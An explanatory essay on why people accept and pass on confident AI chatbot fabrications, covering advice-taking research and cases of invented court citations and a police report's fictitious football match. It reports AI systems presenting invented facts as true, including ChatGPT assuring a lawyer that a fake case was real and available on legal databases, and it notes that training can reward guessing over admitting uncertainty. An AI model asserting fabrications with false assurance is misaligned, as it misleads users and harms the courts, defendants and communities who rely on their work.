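# Why well-meaning people pass on confident AI fabrications as fact

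## How a false answer gets passed on, and how researchers measure it

AI chatbots answer questions in ordinary language using a language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text to match. Chatbots sometimes invent things, such as a court case or a book that doesn't exist. A *fabrication* is a false statement that an AI system produces and presents as fact. The more common word is "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods, though they note that these have little in common with human hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) define it similarly in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, as output that appears plausible but is factually wrong.

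People who encounter an AI fabrication often repeat it in good faith to colleagues or friends, and occasionally to a judge. They first adopt the AI system's answer as their own (*uptake*), then pass it on to other people as fact (*relaying*). There is little research on relaying but plenty on uptake, including psychological research on advice-taking, which began decades before chatbots, and more recent user studies of AI systems.

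The wording of a fabrication gives few signs that it is false because a language model produces the form and content of a sentence by the same process. For example, training text contains many sentences that state someone's date of birth. Their form is regular enough for a model to learn almost perfectly, but the dates follow no pattern. If the text gives a person's birthday once or never, the model has nothing to derive it from, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The model then produces a well-formed sentence containing a guess, and nothing in the process forces the guess to read differently from a well-attested fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different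 titles and years, all wrong. Their theory sets a minimum rate for this kind of error. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training often rewards a guess over "I don't know", so models keep guessing.

### From the answer to the next person

A fabrication goes through several steps before it reaches anyone else, and it can stop spreading at any of them. A person asks a question, or comes across an answer without asking. They judge whether the answer looks right, check it or don't, and decide whether to repeat it. If they do, they either name the chatbot as their source or leave it out.

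Chatbot answers are hard to judge partly because they often appeal to authority but rarely include a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections of real chatbot conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to donate. They examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbot's answer appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, and a written-out web address appeared in 1.33%. A small audit suggests that about a third of the appeals to authority detected by the software were false positives, but correcting for that still leaves roughly sixteen appeals for every web address.

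In the same data, users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges, either by asking for grounds or by disputing it. As a measure of checking, this figure errs in both directions. The logs do not record what people looked up elsewhere, so some who seemed to accept an answer may have verified it in another window. The figure also counts typing "Are you sure?" as checking, though this only sends the question back to the system that produced the claim. Questioning varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth.

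Two surveys cited by Ryser and colleagues found similar results. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI-generated content. These are self-reports about different situations, so the rough match with the 28.7% in the chat logs may well be coincidence.

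The person then chooses whether to answer. In ordinary life, they can say "I don't know" (*suspending judgment*), which keeps them from passing on a fabrication even if they haven't recognized it as one. Many experiments remove this option by requiring a final answer to every question.

Saying "According to ChatGPT, the deadline is Friday" gives the listener a reason for doubt that is missing from "the deadline is Friday." *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that people's willingness to mention AI varied widely and often depended on the audience and the stakes. Some respondents would readily disclose it to avoid taking credit for work they had not done. Others feared that a plain "made with AI" label would erase their own share of the work, and one said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools." According to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived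 Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), disclosing AI use in writing is not yet common practice. People who stay silent out of shame or fear of losing credit are not trying to deceive anyone about facts, but their silence removes the one cue that might have led the recipient to check the claim.

Most experiments stop before anyone passes an answer on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people use AI advice. The measures it describes all concern the participant's own decision, such as the accuracy of the final decision (16 studies), how often people followed wrong advice (13) and how often they changed their answer after seeing the advice (8). A table of earlier user studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also lists mostly measures of reliance and accuracy, though it includes a study of AI-generated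 misinformation that recorded people's intention to share. Whether people accept an answer is a reasonable but loose proxy for whether they pass it on, because they keep many answers to themselves and sometimes forward ones they have never made up their minds about. If 60% of participants in an experiment adopt a false answer, the share who would repeat it to a friend could be higher or lower.

### The Judge-Advisor System

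Much of this research uses a design from Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In a *Judge-Advisor System*, a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. Researchers measure the advice's influence by how much the judge's answer changes.

When the answers are numbers, researchers express the change as the *weight on advice*, or WOA:

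$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Suppose a participant first guesses 143 and settles on 152 after seeing the advice. The participant has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the WOA is 9/20 = 0.45. A WOA of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

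With human advisers, people usually move too little. Logg and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people shifted only about 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice. The benchmark is 50%, at least when the adviser is a single person picked at random. Such an adviser is on average about as good as the judge, and if the two err in opposite directions, averaging cancels part of the error. Advice better than that deserves more weight. The 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the true weight was 164, so the participant who stopped at 152 was still 12 pounds out when full adoption would have left an error of one. Researchers attribute this discounting to egocentrism, and a separate body of work finds that people are overconfident in their own judgment compared with that of their peers. (Whether people discount less when the same advice carries the label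 "algorithm" is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

Logg and colleagues, following earlier practice, counted any WOA below 0 as 0, so someone who moves away from the advice looks the same as someone who ignores it. An average can also mislead. A mean of 0.45 could come from a group in which everybody moves a little under halfway towards the advice, or from one in which 45% adopt it completely and 55% ignore it. Those are very different outcomes if the advice is a fabrication. WOA also requires numerical answers, so it can't be used for many fabrications, such as an invented court case.

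Fabrications spread even though people tend to underweight advice. Part of the explanation is probably that people underweight advice when they have already committed to an answer and want to defend it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People switched in only 34% of cases when the AI system correctly contradicted their wrong first answer, and they kept their answer in 80% of cases when it wrongly contradicted a right one. But somebody who asks a chatbot for a legal precedent or an unfamiliar date usually has no first answer, and WOA is not defined without one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before seeing the advice. Such experiments may well understate how readily people accept an answer to a question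 they could not have answered themselves.

### Following advice and telling good from bad

For answers that are either right or wrong, the simplest measure is the *follow rate*, the share of cases in which people who saw the advice gave it as their own answer. It doesn't measure whether the advice was right. *Overreliance* means following wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct advice. A person who avoids both shows *appropriate reliance*.

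The follow rate alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben each ask an assistant 100 questions, and it answers 80 of each person's questions correctly.

| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Follow rate | Share of followed answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 80% | 5% |

Ana and Ben have the same follow rate, and they might well give the same answer on a questionnaire about how far they trust the assistant. Yet Ana accepts over four times as many falsehoods as Ben. She accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. She lacks Ben's *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust.

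*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which high-school graduates each saw eight AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but in most cases not enough to solve the problem. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw arguments for and against each one. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers, but 47.3% of those accepted by the first group were wrong, compared with 40.9% in the group that saw the arguments. The acceptance rate alone can't show this difference, however large the sample, because it counts right and wrong answers together. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

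Palod and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust". Of all the measures in this literature, it is perhaps the closest to what a recipient would care about, the proportion of false claims among those a person passes on as true. But it depends heavily on how accurate the assistant is. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% in this experiment, where half the answers were wrong by design, but would have a false trust of 10% with an assistant that is right nine times in ten.

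Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer tells a signal from noise, separates discrimination from general willingness to accept. Let H be the rate at which a person follows right advice and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice, and let z convert a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

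where d′ measures discrimination and c measures reluctance to take advice of any kind. Ana's d′ is zero and Ben's is about 2.5. Berger and colleagues applied this model to their ten datasets, counting only the cases in which the AI system disagreed with the person's first answer. Their pooled rates (H = 0.34, F = 0.20) work out at a d′ of about 0.4, which is poor, and a c of about 0.6, which is cautious. The caution was expensive. In every 100 cases, people turned down about 14 corrections that were right and accepted fewer than 3 that were wrong. These were mostly two-way choices with an AI classifier, a long way from a conversation with a fluent chatbot, but they are a useful corrective to the idea that people swallow whatever a machine tells them.

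*Calibration*, a separate property, is the match between stated or perceived confidence and the actual rate of being right. Ryser and colleagues, following an older model of trust in automation, call it overtrust when a user relies on a system more than its reliability warrants, undertrust when the user relies on it too little, and calibrated trust when reliance matches reliability. A user who believes an assistant is right 90% of the time, and is correct about that, is perfectly calibrated but may still have no idea which answers are wrong. Warnings that only lower trust across the board therefore help less than one might hope. If Ana becomes warier and follows only half as many answers, right and wrong alike, she passes on 32 true ones and 8 false ones. That means fewer falsehoods in total, but one in five of the answers she passes on is still false, and she also rejects 32 true answers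 she would otherwise have followed.

Researchers also disagree about how to score cases where the person and the AI system make the same mistake. Suppose someone already believes a false date and the chatbot supplies the same one. The older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in about ten of their 22 studies, counts this as overreliance. A newer method, about equally common, leaves the case out because the advice didn't change the person's answer. It scores only disagreements, measuring how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The newer method better measures how the advice affected the person. But a count of the falsehoods that reach other people should include shared mistakes, because people can pass those on too.

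### Why following can be sensible and still spread falsehoods

Some overreliance results from a good policy rather than carelessness. Suppose a person working alone would get 30 questions in 100 right, and an assistant gets 90 right. If the person always follows the assistant, they also get 90 right, and nothing else they could easily do would be nearly as accurate. But they also pass on 10 false answers in good faith, because they can't tell which ones are false.

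Berger and colleagues give a formula that shows how much room for improvement there is. Write p for the person's accuracy alone and a for the assistant's, and assume that the two err independently and that people keep their answer when the assistant agrees with it. The person's accuracy with advice is then

$$pa + p(1-a)(1-F) + (1-p)\,a\,H$$

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.9, this becomes 0.27 + 0.03(1 − F) + 0.63H. Always following the AI (H = F = 1) would make this person right 90% of the time. Following advice only as often as the people in the ten datasets did (H = 0.34, F = 0.20) would make them right about 51% of the time. If they always knew which of the two answers to prefer, they would be right 93% of the time, but they would still reject only 3 of every 10 false answers. In the other 7 cases their own answer is also wrong, so comparing the two can't help. Only an outside check, or saying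 nothing, would stop them from passing on those 7. Even 3 may be too high, because Berger and colleagues found that people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

The comparison so far assumes that the person would have answered every question anyway, but often they would not. Suppose they really know the answers to the 30 and would have said "I don't know" to the other 70. Without the assistant they pass on 30 true statements and no false ones, and with it they pass on 90 true and 10 false. They are far more informative, but they now also pass on falsehoods, even though they have done nothing foolish.

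Going from 30 true answers and no false ones to 90 true and 10 false adds 60 true answers and 10 false ones, so the change is worthwhile as long as a false answer does less than six times as much harm as a true one does good. That is clearly the case for pub trivia, and clearly not for citations in a court filing. People do adjust for this to some extent: a respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues reported trusting an answer fully when being wrong was acceptable, and at 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. But that judgment considers only the asker's own stakes. When someone passes the answer on, any harm falls on a person who may be using it for a different purpose and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

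## Invented court cases and an invented football match

The best records of people passing on AI fabrications come from courts. The opposing side has good reason to look up a cited case, and when the case doesn't exist, the judge often explains in a published decision how it came to be cited. Such errors are harder to track outside the courts, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, though journalists, software developers and academic researchers have made them too. A British police report from 2025 is an exception, because three official bodies have looked into it. Their findings show how a football match that never took place got from a chatbot to a committee of MPs.

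### A lawyer asks the chatbot to check itself

The first court case of this kind to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge Kevin Castel decided in a federal court in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late, and Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. According to Castel's opinion, Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue this and got a general discussion with no case law. He then asked for supporting cases, and for more cases, and ChatGPT produced them. Six of the cases that ended up in the brief did not exist. Schwartz had worded every request as if there were supporting cases to find.

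Schwartz wasn't licensed to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it without reading the cases. Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find several of the cases. Castel couldn't either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text of the decisions, and the lawyers filed what it generated.

Schwartz tried to check one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. Its answer was that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He also testified that he had typed the citation into a free case-law site and found nothing. That should have been a warning, but he didn't suspect that ChatGPT could make things up. He thought of it as a kind of search engine with access to sources he lacked, so he didn't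 count the empty result against it.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on invented opinions. He found bad faith, largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after others had questioned them. Until then, Schwartz seems simply to have misunderstood what ChatGPT does. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled expecting the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake, but judging by the number of cases since, it didn't.

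### People without a lawyer

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-generated errors. It held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025, when Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 4 June 2026 it held 1,545, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of new decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter. If that pace has held, the total in December 2026 is above 2,200.

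Most of the people in these decisions are not lawyers. About three in five of Charlotin's cases involve people who argue their own case in court, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. The share is 64% in Lee's (2026) provisional count of 100 British entries, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and 78% (87 of 111) in the Canadian decisions reported by Law360 Canada. People often appear without a lawyer at the two tribunals with the most British entries, the Employment Tribunal (24%) and the First-tier Tribunal (21%), which hears disputes over matters such as tax, benefits and immigration.

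The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025) describes a fairly typical example. A mother representing herself in a family case gave the Court of Appeal a long written argument. Some of the decisions it cited did not exist, and others were real but irrelevant. An earlier document arguing that the district judge should step down from her case also contained invented citations. She accepted that she had used AI, and the judges cleared her of any intention to mislead.

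She could have looked the cases up for free. The High Court's 2025 judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* lists places to search, including the National Archives' public database of judgments. The search takes a minute for someone who knows the database exists and can read the string of letters and numbers after a case name. But it would have exposed only the invented cases. To identify the real but irrelevant ones, she would have had to read each decision and work out what it settled, a skill she was presumably using AI to replace.

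Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, says it is "no wonder" that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools. These people usually have no answer of their own before they ask the tool, and without it many would probably have cited no cases at all.

Courts have mostly been lenient with self-represented litigants who cite fabricated cases. In *NCR v KKB*, a July 2025 Alberta decision in Charlotin's database, the court disregarded the fabricated citations and ordered no costs against the litigant. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States had been fined by March 2026. The total who have cited fabricated cases there must be several hundred. The fabrications also take up other people's time, and Lee told the Guardian that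 barristers now have to check whether the authorities in their case papers are genuine.

A lawyer can also submit a client's fabricated citations to a judge. Booth (2025) reported in *Lawyers warned over use of AI after fake case law cited* that 18 of the claimant's 45 case citations in an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank were fictitious. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with publicly available AI tools. His solicitor relied on it without checking, and to anyone reading the document the citations looked like a solicitor's work. The High Court, which dealt with the claim together with *Ayinde*, found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for legal research.

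### A prosecutor's citation

In 2026 a prosecutor in England relied on an invented court case, and her superior did not notice. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the chronology. On 21 April the senior prosecutor, who worked for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence that allegedly took place when he was 11. Her record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. Six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision. The boy challenged it in the High Court, and on 7 October the CPS disclosed the record to his lawyers, who found that there was no such case.

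Nobody inside the CPS noticed the fictitious case in the 24 weeks the record was there. The boy's lawyers caught it in at most eight days, since by 15 October the prosecutor was explaining the citation in a witness statement. She wrote that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The lawyers answered that the legal propositions she attributed to it weren't in that case either. According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the issue was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several of them were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the rest. This may help explain why the CPS missed the false citation, since a senior colleague reading the record would have found familiar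 law with an unfamiliar case name attached.

The judgment contains no finding that AI was involved. That claim comes from the Guardian, which "understands the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search", in a passage reproduced in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may not have chosen to consult a chatbot, because search engines now show AI-written answers to people who haven't asked for one.

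In an earlier CPS case, about extradition to Romania, the CPS's grounds for opposing an appeal cited two non-existent cases, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). A junior barrister then repeated them in a further document, and they went unnoticed when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. The errors were discovered before the full hearing and didn't affect the result. In a commentary quoted by Legal Futures, Lee presents the case as an example of how such errors cascade. The barrister apparently took the false cases from a CPS filing, so distrusting chatbots would not have prevented the mistake.

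### What the counts leave out

None of these collections shows how often people pass on fabrications. They leave out everyone who looked up a case, found nothing and deleted it, and everyone whose invented case went unnoticed. Lee told the Guardian that the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts don't publish their decisions. In 54 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so Law360 Canada treats its total of 211 invented citations as a minimum.

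The high share of self-represented litigants doesn't mean that they are more careless than lawyers. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each makes, which nobody seems to know. Lee warns against reading his percentages as comparative error rates. The same problem affects comparisons among lawyers. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 cases involving lawyers found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. Small firms may check less because they have less money for databases and assistants, or large firms may make the same mistakes but catch them before filing. The rise since 2025 is also ambiguous, because more people use AI and more judges know what to look for.

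Some of the fictitious citations may have nothing to do with AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two non-existent cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but she denied anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court made no finding on their origin. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway, against its own published rule. Her denial doesn't prove that no one used AI. Lee's collection openly includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry doesn't establish anyone used AI.

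### The match that West Ham never played

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters in the ground. The city's Safety Advisory Group, a committee that advises on safety at large events, had decided to exclude them after West Midlands Police recommended it. In a report to the group dated 24 October, the police said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United, in the Europa Conference League, on 9 November 2023.

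The two clubs have never played each other. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Gizmodo notes, and in a different competition. The false sentence has all the parts of a true one, including a date on which European matches did take place. Checking West Ham's past results would have been enough to disprove it.

The police had a reason to look for this information but apparently no obvious source for it. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in January 2026 that an officer had found nothing in the police's own systems and then "basically Googled" it. The tool was in fact Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. In a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, West Midlands Police (2026) said that an intelligence manager ran a Copilot search on 5 September 2025 and emailed the result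 that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan. The silver commander later wrote the report of 24 October.

The force had a process for validating intelligence but did not apply it to part of the report. In an official letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the then Chief Inspector of Constabulary found that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report (Cooke, 2026). The committee's chair told the Commons that she found it "extraordinary" that nobody had cross-checked the information (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

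### How the label disappeared

The description of where the match came from changed as the claim moved up the force and out of it.

| Date | Who passed it on, and to whom | Origin as described at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Silver commander to the Safety Advisory Group | A plain statement of fact in a police report |
| 1 December 2025 | Chief constable to MPs | "Social media scraping" |
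| 6 January 2026 | Chief constable to MPs | A Google search |
| 12 January 2026 | Chief constable to the committee's chair | Microsoft Copilot |

The claim in the first row did the most damage. The advisory group had asked the police for an assessment and received one from a senior officer. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticises the group for not challenging the police more, but accepts that its members would not have wished to second-guess a partner organisation. If the sentence had begun "According to Copilot", somebody might have checked it. Nobody has established why Copilot wasn't mentioned. Staff were not authorised to use it for this work, which gave them a reason to keep quiet, but it is just as possible that the silver commander copied a sentence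 from an old email without thinking about its source.

The Jewish Chronicle reported that on 1 December Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, asked Guildford whether the force had done an AI search and put the result into the document, and that Guildford denied it. On 6 January Guildford told the committee that the force did not use AI. He gave Cooke's inspectors the same answer, but another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". In his letter of apology, which The Jewish Chronicle quotes, Guildford wrote that he had learned of Copilot's role only the previous Friday.

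The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because when he gave evidence on 6 January nobody had told him that the match came from Copilot. Others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had relayed two falsehoods, apparently in good faith: a match that Copilot had invented and his staff's account of where it came from. Even the claim that the match was "Googled" may not have been a lie, because someone who types a question into a search box and reads the answer at the top may not know whether a person or a model wrote it.

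### What the police already expected

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced what the police told the advisory group. The committee agreed. The force spoke to police in the Netherlands, where there had been violence around Maccabi's match against the Amsterdam club Ajax in November 2024, but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark. The Home Secretary told the Commons that Maccabi had played in those three countries more recently and more peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

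Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements from the report of 24 October. One is the West Ham match, and the other seven made the Amsterdam disorder or the Maccabi fans look worse than the evidence supported. For example, according to the report, Maccabi fans threw innocent members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

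People can make errors like these without a chatbot. Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam. The notes kept by West Midlands Police put the figure at about 2,000, and the report put it at 5,000, a number the Dutch commanders remembered mentioning about a match in Paris. Guildford called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". The committee saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query was the source of some of the key claims about Amsterdam, but its published report doesn't clearly separate these from the human errors, so it is impossible to say how much of the exaggeration came from Copilot.

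Confirmation bias explains the Amsterdam claims better than it explains the West Ham match. The sentence about the match, as Cooke quotes it, contains nothing against the fans. The dates also fit poorly, because the force was still planning to admit away supporters in September and changed its mind only after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October. If the search of 5 September produced the match, the intelligence manager was not looking for reasons to ban anyone. The match more likely stayed in the report because it was a dull background detail that supported nobody's argument, so nobody had a reason to check it. The officers who reread the report were presumably concentrating on the parts about violence.

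The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, and according to Cooke the oral briefing that day didn't contain the inaccuracies. The invented match reached the group eight days later, when it met to reconsider, so some headlines went too far in attributing the ban itself to Copilot. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), describes the later report as having "underpinned the decision", which is hard to reconcile with these dates unless it means the decision to keep the ban. Other AI-derived claims may have mattered more. On 10 October, before the decision, a senior officer sent the group's chair a letter about Amsterdam that, according to the Home Affairs Committee, included information from an AI search.

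The consequences were far more serious than in most of the court cases. Guildford left his post, on a full pension according to LBC. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that he, a senior officer and a staff member were under investigation for possible gross misconduct, and two more officers for possible misconduct, but stressed that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's full report recommends that chief constables put strict quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, and that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI.

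### Causes that arrive together

In both the courts and the police force, people who were challenged often supplied more material instead of checking what they had. When Castel demanded copies of the cases, Schwartz had ChatGPT write them. When the boy's lawyers questioned *R v J*, the prosecutor offered another case that, in their view, didn't support her point. When the advisory group asked West Midlands Police for a clearer rationale, the police supplied longer and less accurate documents, and when MPs asked about the match, Guildford went back to the people who had given it to him. Each time, the question went back to the source of the error, while the people who found the errors checked other sources. Avianca's lawyers searched legal databases, and the Sunday Times, which first cast public doubt on the police report, telephoned the Dutch police.

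These cases are much less useful for explaining why people believed the fabrications. Schwartz thought that ChatGPT was a search engine and could not invent a case. He also badly needed a legal authority, had no other way to find one, and was looking at citations in perfect legal form. Any of these might have been enough to convince him. The intelligence manager had found nothing in the police database, but had an answer from Copilot complete with a date and a competition, and may or may not have had any particular faith in the tool. Everyone who later passed the fabrications on was trusting a colleague, so their opinion of AI mattered little.

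The records also don't show what would have happened under different circumstances. Schwartz might have doubted a hesitant answer, or he might have needed the cases too much to care. To find out, researchers have to give many people the same false answer and change one thing at a time, beginning with whether those people think it came from a machine or a person.

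## Experiments on whether people favour advice labelled as an algorithm's

In each of their main experiments, Logg and colleagues showed everybody the same advice, but told half the participants that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from people. If the first group moves closer to the advice, the reason must be what they believe about algorithms, because almost nothing else differs. Logg and colleagues call this extra weight *algorithm appreciation*. The experiments show how a belief about machines affects how much people follow advice, but because the advice was generally good, they don't show that the belief harmed anyone.

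### The same number under two labels

The photograph experiment, in which everyone received the estimate of 163 pounds, was the first of three. In the second, participants predicted where ten songs would rank in that week's Billboard "Hot 100" chart. In the third, they read a description of a man or a woman, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the first person would find the second and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. The advice was always the average of earlier participants' answers. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so both labels were true.

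| Task | Participants | WOA, labelled "algorithm" | WOA, labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the photograph experiment, the algorithm label also raised people's confidence in their estimates more. On a scale of 0 to 100, their confidence that they were within 10 pounds rose from about 71 to 80 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, and from 71 to 75 when it was labelled as other people's. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did, and people who were better with numbers relied on it more.

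Most specialists would not have predicted these results. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the matchmaking experiment, and more accurate predictions earned a better chance of a $100 bonus. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm", 42% described a calculation or an equation and 26% a step-by-step procedure. The label therefore probably made participants think of arithmetic, which is more dependable than a language model's account of a court case. The other label attributed the advice to anonymous members of the public with no special knowledge of songs or strangers' weights, so participants had some reason to prefer the algorithm.

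In the photograph experiment, the advice was one pound from the truth, and the people who gave it more weight ended up more accurate. The same extra weight would make people less accurate if the advice were badly wrong. Suppose the true weight is 164 pounds, someone guesses 150, and the advice is 220. With a WOA of 0.30 their final estimate is 171, which is 7 pounds too high. With a WOA of 0.45 it is 181.5, which is 17.5 pounds too high, so the label more than doubles the error. This assumes that people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. The weight participants gave to the 163 pounds didn't depend on their own first estimate, which supports the assumption a little, but nobody in the experiment was given advice as far off as 220.

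### When people's own judgment is the alternative

People also preferred the algorithm when they could compare the two sources directly. In a further experiment, 52 participants chose between advice from another participant and advice from an algorithm, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In Experiment 3, 403 people estimated how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any data, they chose whose estimate would decide the bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people were more confident in their own estimates (2.86)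 than in another participant's (2.53).

Experiment 4 compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government or its contractors. Both groups estimated a weight from the photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, generally below the 30% usual in advice-taking research. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice had the algorithm label.

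Logg and colleagues came closest to testing bad advice with one of those forecasts. They told participants there was a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December. Anyone who ignored that advice probably did better. The accuracy comparison pools all three forecasts, though, so the professionals' resistance to advice may have helped them on this question and still hurt them overall.

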